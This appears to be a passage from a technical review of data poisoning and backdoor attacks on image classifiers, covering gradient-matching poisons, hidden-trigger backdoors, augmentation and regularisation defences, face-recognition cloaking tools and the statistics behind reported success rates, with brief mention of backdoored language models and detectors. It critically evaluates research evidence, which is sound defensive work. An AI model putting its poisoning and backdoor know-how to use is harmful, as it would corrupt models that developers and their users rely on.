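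Including random crops when crafting the poisons was not enough to make them work. Geiping and colleagues kept the crops and the rest of their procedure but replaced the gradient matching objective with those of older attacks. On a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the feature collision objective succeeded 1.25% of the time and the Bullseye Polytope objective 3.75%, compared with 90% for gradient matching. The older objectives target the network's internal representation, which a victim training from scratch learns anew. They did much better on a shallower six-layer network with an ε of 32, succeeding 52.5% and 78.75% of the time, respectively.

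The attack also scaled to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. With 0.05% of the images altered and an ε of 8, it succeeded against 80% of ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. Preparing the poisons took under four hours on one GPU, compared with an estimated 500 days for an earlier attack. Random crops helped by replacing the many substitute networks that the earlier attack had needed.

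Success was much lower when the attacker didn't know the victim's system. Geiping and colleagues uploaded one poisoned ImageNet dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. The wrong label entered the model's top five guesses in all five runs but became its first guess only once. That test used an ε of 32, four times the limit in the 80% result. On Schwarzschild and colleagues' shared benchmark, preparing the poisons on six networks of three designs raised the average success rate from about 30% to 41%. Nearly all of that gain came from VGG11, where success rose from 8% to 35%, but the six networks included the victim's own design.

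### Mixing pictures together

Victims can use stronger augmentation than crops and flips. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested methods that developers already used to improve accuracy:

- Mixup averages two pictures pixel by pixel and mixes their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture onto another and mixes the labels by area.
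- Cutout erases a random rectangle.
- MaxUp makes several augmented versions of a picture and trains on the one with the largest error.

Three members of the team had helped design Witches' Brew, the targeted poisoning attack they tested. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and an ε of 16. They also ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the victim's augmentation and prepares the poisons on a network trained with it. For comparison, they included DP-SGD, which adds random noise to the training gradients to limit the influence of any single image. All figures below are percentages.

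| Victim's training | Success, basic attack | Success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90 | 90 | 92.1 |
| Mixup | 45 | 72 | 91.5 |
| Mixup of four pictures | 5 | 55 | 87.5 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.6 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81.25 | 91.6 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5 | 20 | 86.1 |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1 | 40 | 81.6 |

Ordinary mixup halved the success rate of the basic attack with almost no loss of accuracy. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that a targeted poison makes the network assign a small, irregular region around the target picture to the wrong class. Mixup trains the network to change its answer gradually between training pictures, which tends to remove such regions.

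The adaptive attack regained much of its lost effectiveness, reaching a 72% success rate against mixup. Only MaxUp and the noisier DP-SGD kept its success rate well below half, and they lowered accuracy by 6 and 10 points respectively. The paper's title claims there is no accuracy tradeoff, which therefore holds for the milder methods but not for these two.

These figures are rough because the researchers report 20 runs per entry, which gives a standard error of about 11 points for a rate near 50%. The adaptive attack on CutMix scored lower than the basic one even though the attacker knew more, but chance could easily produce that gap. Twenty runs with one victim each can only give multiples of 5%, so the researchers probably calculated some entries, such as 1% and 72%, differently.

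For the backdoor test, they added a 4×4 patch to training pictures of one class and kept the correct labels. They then put the patch on pictures from another class and counted how many the network assigned to the patched class. They did this with the whole class patched (10% of the training set) and with a tenth of it patched (1%).

| Victim's training | Success, all patched | Clean accuracy | Success, 10% patched | Clean accuracy |
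|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

CutMix helped against the patch, while mixup did little. Mixup averages two images, so the whole patch remains, only fainter, and the mixed label still includes the attacker's class. CutMix can cut through the patch or paste over it. Mixup did better than CutMix against the basic attack with the optimised poisons of Witches' Brew, possibly because averaging dilutes every pixel change while CutMix leaves most of them at full strength.

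The 9-point rise in accuracy with CutMix that the abstract highlights, from 85% to 94%, occurred only when the attacker had patched every training picture in one class. The network had then learned to recognise that class largely by the patch, so it failed on ordinary test pictures of it. The class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, which roughly matches the accuracy lost. CutMix repaired this damage, but accuracy rose by only one point when a tenth of the class was patched. These figures are averages over four runs. The test used only correctly labelled pictures, so it does not measure protection against a patch with changed labels.

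*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) gives another reason to mix pictures. It studies semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training pictures have labels. Mixing spreads a trigger over pictures of every class, so the trigger stops predicting any one of them. However, the drop in ASR that the paper reports, from 90% to 1%, comes from blurring the pictures and changing the training objective. Mixing was added to recover the accuracy lost through those two changes.

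### A hidden backdoor for training from scratch

*Witches' Brew* uses gradient matching to make a network misclassify one picture. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to a hidden-trigger backdoor, which keeps the patch out of the training data and must work on any picture of a chosen class. The formula is almost the same, but it replaces the gradient of a single target with the average gradient over many patched pictures, all given the attacker's label.

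The poisons consist of small pixel changes, so crops and flips should weaken them, and Souri and colleagues also optimised them through random augmentation. In addition, they placed the patch at random positions while computing the gradient, poisoned the pictures with the largest gradients, and retrained the substitute network on the poisoned data four times during preparation. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the attack success rate (ASR) was 19% with the patch fixed in a corner, 34% with random positions and 85% with all three changes. The 85% result used 500 poisoned pictures, or 10% of the attacked class, and an ε of 16. The ASR fell to 37% with an ε of 8 and to 25% with 50 poisons.

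Augmentation did not stop the attack. When the victim used mixup, the attack success rate fell from 85% to 70%, but the 70% figure has a standard error of about 11 points, so the drop may be chance. At an ε of 16, the two older backdoors from the shared rerun averaged about 4% on networks trained from scratch, while the new one averaged 80%.

Those high figures assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time against other architectures, and poisons made on several networks, none with the victim's architecture, averaged 54%. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of images poisoned, the ASR was 44% for a ResNet-18, and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Souri and colleagues report that success varied widely between class pairs, from almost complete to very little, and advise caution about expecting such methods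 to work on other people's data.

### Adding generated pictures

Some developers with few pictures enlarge their training sets with an image generator, a practice called generative data augmentation. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, tested clean-label backdoors on six small datasets, three of which had only 100 pictures per class. They poisoned 20% of the attacked class. In the tests with generative augmentation, they added four generated pictures for each original and put the triggers in generated pictures. The table shows the average ASR across the six datasets.

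| Attack | Original pictures only | With generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues' patch, correct labels | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Refool (reflections as the trigger) | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Narcissus | 25.3% | 18.4% |
| COMBAT | 22.7% | 7.9% |
| InvLBA (the new attack) | not tested | 71.7% |

Five of the six older attacks weakened, but four of the six had barely worked before, so only the drops for Narcissus and COMBAT are informative. Sleeper Agent scored 4.2%, far below the 85% its designers reported. On the small version of CIFAR-10, it scored 10% before any generated images were added. The victim there had 1,000 training images instead of 50,000, and the attacker had about 20 poisons instead of 500, which probably explains much of the gap.

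The experiment shows that existing triggers work less well when an attacker adds them to generated pictures. It doesn't show that generated pictures dilute poison already in a dataset, because the poisoned pictures were themselves generated. Xiang and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks to the object remaining easier to recognise after the attacker adds the trigger, so that a network in training relies less on the trigger. On one dataset, a clean network's average confidence in the correct class was 0.33 for original pictures with triggers and 0.45 for generated ones. But this explanation is incomplete at best, because on a dataset of pet photographs confidence rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, yet COMBAT's ASR still fell from 18% to 4%.

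Their own attack, InvLBA, inserts the trigger during image generation, in the compressed representation that the generator later turns into pixels. Its attack success rate ranged from 40% on a dataset with 196 types of car to 98% on the small CIFAR-10. The attack poisons a large share of the attacked class, and the attacker must either control how the pictures are generated or supply them, so someone who only posts photographs online could not carry it out.

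A developer who downloads an image generator could give an attacker that control. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a tampered generator whose pictures match the user's request but contain a hidden trigger whenever they show the attacked class. Classifiers trained on those pictures acquire the backdoor. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes a similar attack that requires no access to the generator after the victim has installed it.

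Ordinary augmentation software can also carry an attack. In the rotation experiment by Rance and colleagues, malicious augmentation code rotated pictures and changed their labels during training. The stored dataset contained no poison, so inspecting it would have found nothing. They predicted but did not test that strong augmentation of the kind Borgnia and colleagues recommend would help less here, because a later crop or mix doesn't undo the rotation.

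## What changes when the victim chooses the model and training settings?

An attacker who poisons public data can't adjust a poisoned picture once somebody has downloaded it, so the poison has to be finished before the victim trains. The victim then picks the network's architecture, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of passes over the data, the data augmentation, and how strongly to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely. Developers call such settings hyperparameters because people choose them, whereas training sets the weights.

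Poisons built for one network can fail on another, as happened in the shared rerun, which changed the victim's architecture and optimiser. Few experiments test the other settings one at a time. Researchers usually pick one set of hyperparameters for the victim, often the one that suits their network best, and use it in every trial. A hundred such trials give a reliable success rate against that victim but don't show how the rate would vary between victims.

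Some attackers do choose the settings, such as the dishonest training company that Gu and colleagues described. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, consider a similar attacker, who fine-tunes a language model and shares it on a public platform such as Hugging Face. They point out that attackers who can only supply data usually keep the poison rate at 5% or less, to avoid alerting the model's builder. A malicious builder doesn't need to hide the poison during training and could poison most or all of the data, so its success rates, like those of Gu and colleagues, don't apply to attackers who can only supply data.

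### Backdoors in three networks

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, varied both the victim's choices and the attacker's. In their scenario, a developer fine-tunes a pretrained network on a poisoned public dataset, then trains it a little more on a smaller clean set collected in-house. The victim networks were ResNet-50, a common image network, and two networks designed by automated search, NasNet and the smaller NasNet-Mobile. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and Flowers, which has 4,242 larger photographs of five kinds of flower.

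The attacker put a trigger on some training pictures and changed their labels to a chosen class. There were four triggers:

- a black square in a fixed position
- the same square in a random position
- faint stripes that follow a sine wave
- a faint "low-variance" pattern, built from features that differ little between the dataset's pictures

Poisoned pictures replaced 10% of the chosen class, or about 2% of all training pictures in Flowers and 1% in CIFAR-10. Each of the fifteen classes was the chosen class in turn, with every combination of three networks and four triggers, for a total of 180 runs. The table shows the average ASR in percent, before and after the extra training on clean data.

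| Dataset and network | Fixed square | Random square | Sine stripes | Low-variance pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 75 → 8 | 64 → 9 | 24 → 6 | 26 → 5 |
| Flowers, NasNet | 65 → 18 | 58 → 14 | 18 → 6 | 6 → 4 |
| Flowers, NasNet-Mobile | 33 → 5 | 15 → 5 | 14 → 6 | 12 → 6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 74 → 4 | 61 → 4 | 90 → 6 | 55 → 5 |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet | 74 → 9 | 53 → 8 | 63 → 8 | 6 → 2 |
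| CIFAR-10, NasNet-Mobile | 67 → 5 | 43 → 3 | 79 → 8 | 16 → 5 |

Before the clean training, the attack success rate ranged from 6% to 90%. On CIFAR-10, the low-variance pattern worked on 55% of pictures when the victim used ResNet-50 and on 6% with NasNet. The stripes were the best trigger against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and the worst against the same network on Flowers. A paper that tested only one row of this table could have reported either a powerful attack or a useless one.

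Small differences in the table mean little because each Flowers figure averages only five runs and each CIFAR-10 figure ten, with one run per class. When Truong and colleagues later did 50 runs of the fixed square against ResNet-50 on Flowers, the average was 82% instead of 75%.

The 90% ASR for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 is also poor evidence about deployed networks, because few developers would have deployed a network that classified only about 74% of ordinary pictures correctly. Truong and colleagues say their networks fell short of the best published accuracy because they trained on only about 60% of the data, but NasNet trained on the same share and reached 93%, so this doesn't explain ResNet-50's low accuracy.

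The models also trained for different numbers of passes over the data. Training stopped when accuracy had not improved for five passes, which took about 15 passes for ResNet-50, 17 for NasNet and 27 for NasNet-Mobile. NasNet-Mobile was therefore exposed to the poison most often, yet on Flowers it was the hardest to attack with three of the four triggers. The exact stopping point can also matter. In one CIFAR-10 test with a fully opaque trigger, the ASR was 0%, which the researchers attributed partly to when training happened to end. An opaque full-image trigger makes all the test pictures identical, so the network gets either all of them wrong or none.

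Regularisation methods stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Truong and colleagues tested four of them on ResNet-50 with the Flowers pictures and the fixed square, at 50 runs each. Without regularisation, the average ASR was 82%. The most effective method, soft nearest neighbours loss, cut it to 51%, though its results varied more from run to run. This method adds a term to the training objective that depends on how close pictures lie to each other in the network's internal representation. Contrastive loss, which pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes other classes away, and logit squeezing, which penalises large output scores, helped less.

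Manifold mixup, which blends the internal representations of two pictures, was the only method that did not lower the ASR. Ordinary mixup had also done little against a patch in tests by Borgnia and colleagues. The three methods that helped reduced accuracy only slightly, but even with the best of them the trigger worked on about half of the pictures.

A victim who tunes for accuracy alone would find the safer settings only by luck. In all runs before clean training, accuracy on poisoned and clean validation images differed by at most three points, and the choice of trigger barely affected it.

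The attacker's choices mattered as much as the victim's. Taking the same number of poisoned images from all the other classes instead of just one raised the ASR of the stripes on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 97% against ResNet-50 and from 27% to 73% against NasNet. But an attacker who can't see the victim's network can only test such options on another network and hope the results carry over.

### A few passes over clean data

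Extra training on clean pictures reduced the ASR more than any regularisation method did. The victim trained for a few passes on a clean set a quarter the size of the poisoned one. The ASR fell to 9% or less in every case except NasNet on Flowers, where it was 18% with the fixed square and 14% with the random one. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall.

Some of the low figures may still reflect a weak backdoor. NasNet misclassifies about 7% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so if its mistakes were spread evenly, it would put a picture into any particular wrong class less than 1% of the time. It put 9% of the pictures with the fixed square into the attacker's class. The backdoor may not explain the whole gap, because the square covers part of the picture and could itself cause some mistakes. Clean training also failed in some tests with much more opaque stripes or low-variance patterns, though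 a person would notice the trigger in those pictures.

This remedy also needs a trusted set of images for the same task. A developer that gets all its data from the web does not have one.

### Adjusting regularisation to poisoned data

A victim with trusted data can also use it to choose hyperparameters. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) argued in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* that earlier evaluations had left this out and so made models look more fragile than they are. They studied the older kind of poisoning, which raises a model's error on inputs in general. Xiao and colleagues (2015) had found regularised linear classifiers very vulnerable to it, but had kept the strength of regularisation constant however much poison the attacker added.

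Their main example, L2 regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights to the training error:

training objective = L(T, w) + (e^λ / 2) ‖w‖²

L is the error on the training set T, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights w. The hyperparameter λ sets the size of the penalty. With a small λ, the model can use large weights to fit a few unusual training points. A large λ keeps the weights small, so a few poisoned points change the model less. If λ is too large, the model can't fit the ordinary data either.

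The researchers added one poisoned point to a two-class example with 32 training points. It moved the decision boundary of an unregularised classifier a long way, but barely moved that of a strongly regularised one. For each place where the attacker could put the poison, they then found the regularisation strength, λ, that gave the lowest error on trusted data. The best λ was largest where the poison could do the most damage. A test that keeps λ constant therefore leaves out a correction that a victim would make through ordinary tuning.

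To include it, the researchers wrote the attack as an optimisation problem with two levels. At the inner level, the victim trains on the poisoned data with some value of λ and gets the weights w*. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the poisoned points P to make the error on a trusted set V as large as possible, while the victim chooses λ to make the same error as small as possible:

min over λ, max over P of L(V, w*)

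where w* = argmin over w of [ L(T ∪ P, w) + (e^λ / 2) ‖w‖² ]

T ∪ P is the clean training data plus the poison. The earlier studies fixed λ in advance and solved only the attacker's half of the problem.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a realistic model, so the researchers approximate it. They train the model for a set number of steps, then go back through those steps to calculate how a small change in each poisoned point, or in λ, would have changed the final error. They move the poisoned points to raise the error, adjust λ to lower it, and repeat the process. This may not find the best solution for either side.

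One experiment attacked a small neural network that told dogs from fish, trained on 512 pictures with 171 trusted ones. With almost no regularisation, poisoning 16.6% of the training data raised its test error to 12%. When the regularisation strength λ was learned along with the attack, the error rose moderately and stopped rising at about 10% poison. A large constant λ also kept the network stable under attack, but gave a higher error than the learned λ when there was no attack.

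In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 5,000 training pictures, poison rates of up to 35% and a second penalty, L1, which depends on the absolute size of the weights. The pattern was the same, and the learned λ grew with the amount of poison before levelling off. Regularisation made a bigger difference for neural networks than for linear classifiers, probably because a more flexible model gives the attacker more ways to move the decision boundary.

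This is good evidence that a constant λ exaggerates the damage for a victim who retunes, but it does not apply to a victim who sets λ once on clean data and leaves it alone. The researchers tested that second case on linear classifiers, choosing λ by cross-validation, and the attacks were very effective. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, therefore advise organisations that train on untrusted data to readjust their hyperparameters regularly.

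The trusted set is essential, and cross-validation on the collected data could not replace it because every split would contain poison, including the parts used for checking. A larger trusted set was not always better, since the attacker in these experiments also knows the trusted set. With the learned λ, a smaller trusted set gave lower error on two of the three datasets and higher error on CIFAR-10.

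Tuning λ on trusted data is also unlikely to help much against a backdoor, although the researchers did not test one. Tuning raises λ because the poison increases the error on trusted data, but a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary pictures almost unchanged, so the victim would have little reason to change λ. The researchers left targeted attacks, which also affect few ordinary inputs, to later work.

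The experiments still favour the attacker by assuming that they know the training data, the model and the trusted set, and can adapt the poison as λ changes. The researchers call these assumptions unrealistic in most cases and use them to measure the worst case. An attacker who had to publish the poison before the victim tuned the training settings would probably do less damage.

### Altered photographs and later face-recognition models

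In face recognition, people had already posted poisoned photos online when new models appeared. Fawkes, the photo-altering tool that Goldblum and colleagues discussed, and the similar LowKey slightly change a person's pictures before they are posted. If a company collects these pictures to train a face-recognition system, the system should learn misleading features and fail to recognise the person in an ordinary photograph. In poisoning terms, the person who wants privacy is the attacker and the company is the victim.

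Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that tools that alter photographs to thwart facial recognition fail because the user has to commit to one alteration, while the company can keep the photographs and train on them again years later with any method that exists by then. Faces change slowly, so even if a new version of the tool beats the company's latest model, the company can ignore the new photographs and rely on the old ones. The researchers conclude that there can't be an arms race, since improving the tool doesn't protect pictures already collected.

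They tested the tools on FaceScrub, a set of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person altered all of their training pictures and the other 529 altered none. The system used a pretrained network to turn every picture into a list of numbers, and identified a new, unaltered photograph by finding the training picture with the closest list. The error rate is the share of the person's new photographs that the system misidentified, averaged over 20 people. With the standard network WebFace, the error rate was 8% for people who had altered nothing and between 55% and 77% for people who had used one of the tools.

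How well each tool worked depended on the recognition network. In the table, "worked" means that the tool raised the error far above its normal level.

| Recognition network | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | LowKey (January 2021) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | worked | worked | worked |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | failed | worked | worked |
| Celeb1M | failed | worked | worked |
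| MagFace (March 2021) | failed | worked | failed |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on faces | failed | failed | failed |
| WebFace, retrained on altered pictures | failed | failed | failed |

The first public version of Fawkes, which people had downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021, worked only against the network its designers had used to prepare the alterations. Version 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on Celeb1M, again the network its designers had targeted, but failed against MagFace. Both networks are ResNets trained on the same collection of celebrity faces, and the main difference the researchers describe is the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Updating the tool didn't protect early users either. When a person had altered half of their photos with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0, Celeb1M misidentified them in only 6% of new photos.

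LowKey worked better. Of the networks trained without knowledge of the tools, only CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers fine-tuned on faces, resisted it. LowKey still roughly doubled CLIP's error, from 8% on faces in general to 16% for people who had used the tool.

The researchers got that result by averaging CLIP's fine-tuned weights with its original ones, at 60% and 40%. After ordinary fine-tuning alone, CLIP recognised more than 95% of faces but lost most of its resistance to the alterations, which the averaging restored. The researchers report this mixture together with its score against LowKey, so it isn't clear that a company unaware of the tool would have chosen the same one.

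The experiments are also weaker evidence about the effect of time than the argument suggests. MagFace appeared a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so those tools failed against different models rather than later ones. A separate experiment tests the effect of time more directly, using ordinary photographs from ImageNet that were altered to fool four networks available in 2015. A network from December 2015 had the correct label among its top five guesses for only 36% of the altered pictures, while a network from October 2020 did for 86%. The experiment altered test pictures rather than training data, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

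A company that knows about the tools doesn't have to wait. Because both were public, the researchers could run them on pictures of 265 people and retrain WebFace on the original and altered versions together. The network learned to treat the two versions alike, and its error for other people who had used the tools was no higher than for the average person. The researchers also trained a detector that identified 99.8% of the pictures altered with the tools' strongest settings. A company could use such a detector to discard altered pictures, and the researchers warn that police could use one to single out people who try to hide from facial recognition.

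Robustness did not have to reduce accuracy. The researchers ran MagFace first and passed a photo to a more robust network only when MagFace's confidence was low, which happened for fewer than 2% of unaltered photos. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and kept most of the more robust network's protection against altered photos.

The error rate also depends on how the company turns the network into a classifier. When it trained only a new last layer on top of a fixed network, Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey caused error rates of 93% or more. When it fine-tuned the whole network or matched pictures by similarity, the error rate was between 73% and 77%. Shafahi and colleagues, studying a different attack, also found that victims were easiest to poison when they retrained only the last layer.

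Real companies would face harder conditions in some ways, because the test pictures were curated, cropped and aligned, and only one person at a time used a protection tool. In other ways the experiments favoured the user, because all of that person's training pictures were altered and the system had to name the person on its first guess, whereas police might accept a list of 50 candidates. A single unaltered picture online sharply reduced the protection, and most people already have unaltered pictures online.

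The argument is strongest for privacy, where a user's poison has to work against every future model, whereas a malicious poisoner needs to succeed only once. If a backdoor works against the model that a company deploys this year, a more robust model next year does not undo the harm already done. The attacker can also put new poison online for the company's next round of data collection. So later models can make published success rates out of date, but a company can't rely on them to protect the model it trains today.

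### Default settings and defences

Researchers who test a defence also choose the attacker's settings, and a convenient choice can make the defence look too good. Das and colleagues note that most defences for language models have been tested against small poison rates, which suit an attacker who only supplies data but not one who builds the model. A 2025 study of backdoor detection for language models found that detectors that did well against backdoors trained with default settings could do much worse against backdoors trained with other settings.

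## How much reported success rests on few trials and favourable targets?

Two researchers can run the same attack with the same settings and get different success rates. Training a network involves random choices, such as the starting weights, the order of the pictures, and how they are cropped and flipped. A number called the seed fixes these choices for each run, so changing it gives a somewhat different network. If the victim starts from a pretrained network, the success rate depends on which one is used. In targeted poisoning, it also depends on the target picture, the pictures used to make the poison, and the pair of classes, such as airplanes to be mislabelled as frogs.

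A backdoor success rate of 90% over 10,000 test pictures is a very precise measurement of one trained network. It counts as only a single trial of how well the attack would work on another network, because the experiment varied the pictures but not the network.

The ASR can vary widely between runs of the same test. In *SoK*, a survey of backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran one test ten times for each of a set of defences, using the patch attack of Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and a poison rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. A researcher could therefore wrongly infer from steady accuracy that the ASR was steady too.

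### How far chance can move a success rate

The standard error estimates how far a measured success rate is likely to be from the true one. For a rate p measured over N independent trials, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

When Schwarzschild and colleagues reran feature collision, they measured a 92% success rate over 100 trials, which has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about two thirds of their results would fall within one standard error of the true rate, and about 95% within two. The same 92% over 30 trials would have a standard error of 5 points, and a 70% rate over ten trials would have one of about 14 points. An attack that really works half the time would succeed in seven or more of ten trials about 17% of the time.

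Because N is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many trials, each with a newly trained network.

The formula fails near 0% and 100%. Ten successes in ten trials would give a standard error of zero, which is wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues set p to one half when they saw fewer than five successes or five failures. This gives the largest possible error, so they report 100% over 100 trials as 100% ± 5. Another approach is to find the lowest true rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time. For ten trials that rate is 74%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05, so a perfect score is compatible with an attack that fails a quarter of the time.

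The sample size behind a success rate should count only independent trials. The 32.5% success rate that Geiping and colleagues measured against data augmentation came from 80 runs on only ten targets. Attacks on the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so the standard error is about 12 points, compared with about 5 if all 80 runs had been independent.

### Trials in the original papers

When Shafahi and colleagues attacked networks in which every layer is retrained, they ran 30 trials for each number of poisons. They drew the target and starting pictures at random from a fixed pair of classes, then repeated the trials with a second pair to check that the results did not depend on the first. The 60% success rate they reported for 50 poisons came from making the network mistake birds for dogs, which they found easier than making it mistake airplanes for frogs. With 30 trials, that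 rate has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

"Poison Frogs!" also tested whether some targets are easier than others. The targets were the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, and each was attacked with 50 poisoned frogs. The attack worked on 70% of these airplanes and on 53% of randomly chosen ones. If the 53% also comes from 30 trials, the 17-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that low-confidence targets are easier.

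Zhu and colleagues tested the convex polytope attack in 50 trials. They picked one pair of classes at random, frogs to be mistaken for ships, and used it for every CIFAR-10 test. Each trial targeted a different frog but used the same five ship pictures to make the poisons and the same trained copy of each victim network. At a success rate near 50%, 50 trials give a standard error of 7 percentage points, but this measures only the variation between frogs. Other ships, other classes or another copy of the network might have raised or lowered all 50 results together.

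They also chose the victim's settings to suit the attack. The victim's learning rate was high enough for it to fit all 500 fine-tuning images, including the poisons, as the guarantee behind convex polytope requires. They argued that a sensible developer would train that far anyway, citing evidence that networks often keep improving on new images after fitting their training data perfectly. That is reasonable for an ordinary victim, but it doesn't cover one who stops training early or regularises strongly.

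According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the hidden-trigger backdoor was tested on randomly chosen class pairs, but in only ten trials on CIFAR-10. If the true success rate were 50%, the standard error would be 16 percentage points.

The fixed pairs made the published success rates less general, but tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues give no sign that they made the rates too high. The researchers ran 100 trials on each original pair in their recreated setups. Feature collision succeeded in 80% of trials on airplanes and frogs, compared with 92% on random pairs. Convex polytope succeeded in 83% on frogs and ships, compared with 88%. The original pairs were therefore no easier than random ones. The airplane and frog pair was probably harder, since 12 points is about two and a half standard errors of the difference, but the five-point gap for convex polytope may be chance. The researchers'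 statement that success rates "change dramatically" with random pairs is stronger than these two results support.

### Easy and hard targets

Some targets are much easier to attack than others, and running more trials does not remove that difference. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, using the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew*. They attacked each of 100 airplane images from the CIFAR-10 test set nine times, once for every wrong class, at a poison rate of 1%. They tested each of the 900 combinations on eight victim models trained from new random weights.

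The average success rate was 78.94%, but few combinations were close to it. The attack worked on all eight victims in 58.67% of combinations and on three or fewer in 17.44%. Chance can't explain this spread. If every combination had had the same 79% chance of success, the attack would have worked on all eight victims in only about 15% of combinations and on three or fewer in about 1%.

The researchers wanted to predict which targets are easy without running any attack. Their idea is that a picture the network finds easy to classify will be hard to poison. They train many networks on clean data and check after every pass whether each network classifies the target correctly. The share of correct answers is the ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA):

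EPA = (1 / MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1{f_{m,n}(xₜ) = yₜ}

Here xₜ is the target picture, yₜ is its true label, and f_{m,n} is network m after n passes over the data. 1{…} equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The CIFAR-10 experiments used M = 100 networks and N = 40 passes, which gives 4,000 checks per picture. A picture that nearly every network gets right from early in training has an EPA close to 1. If the predictions keep changing, the picture probably lies near a boundary between classes, and a little poison can push it across.

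For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues took the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes. They attacked every picture towards all nine wrong classes with eight victims each, 72,000 runs in total. Among airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA pictures and 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA ones. The gap was smaller in classes that are easier to poison. Dogs showed almost none at a poison rate of 1%, but it opened up as the researchers reduced the poison:

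| Poison rate | Success on high-EPA dogs | Success on low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.75% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

In a test with ten high-EPA (hard) and ten low-EPA (easy) pictures, the attack succeeded on the hard ones 64% of the time with 500 altered images, a poison rate of 1%, and only 73% of the time with 2,500, a rate of 5%. On the easy ones it reached 70% with 50 altered images. An attack can therefore look strong or weak at the same budget, depending on which pictures the researchers pick.

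In one test on airplanes, the confidence of finished clean networks did not show which targets were easier to attack. The networks were more than 99.8% confident in the right label for both the high-EPA group and a group with somewhat lower EPA, but the attack worked on 47% of the first group and 91% of the second.

Part of the gap arises because clean networks already misclassify some of the pictures that are easy to attack. They labelled one car correctly in fewer than 3% of checks (an EPA of 0.0275), and the attack on it "succeeded" 98.61% of the time. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of picture and wrong class, the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues describe removing these cases from a later analysis, but not from the comparison of 47% with 94%.

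Their transfer-learning test avoids this problem because it used only pictures that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA pictures and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%. These results are better evidence than the comparison by Shafahi and colleagues that some correctly classified targets are much easier to poison than others.

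EPA predicts attack success well at the extremes but poorly for ordinary pictures. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with success was −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.144 for gradient matching, where it accounted for about 2% of the variation. The prediction failed on TinyImageNet. When the researchers used gradient matching to make networks misclassify pictures of one class as another, it succeeded on 66% of high-EPA pictures and 25% of low-EPA ones, the reverse of what they expected. They think 500 pictures per class were too few for the networks to learn the classes well, which made the record of right and wrong answers too noisy to be useful.

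The wrong class also matters. Averaged over the 100 ships tested, the attack succeeded 67% of the time for the hardest wrong class and 93% for the easiest. EPA gives the same score for every wrong class, so the researchers added a second measure, the poisoning distance:

δ = min{η > 0 : f(xₜ; w − ηg) = y_p}

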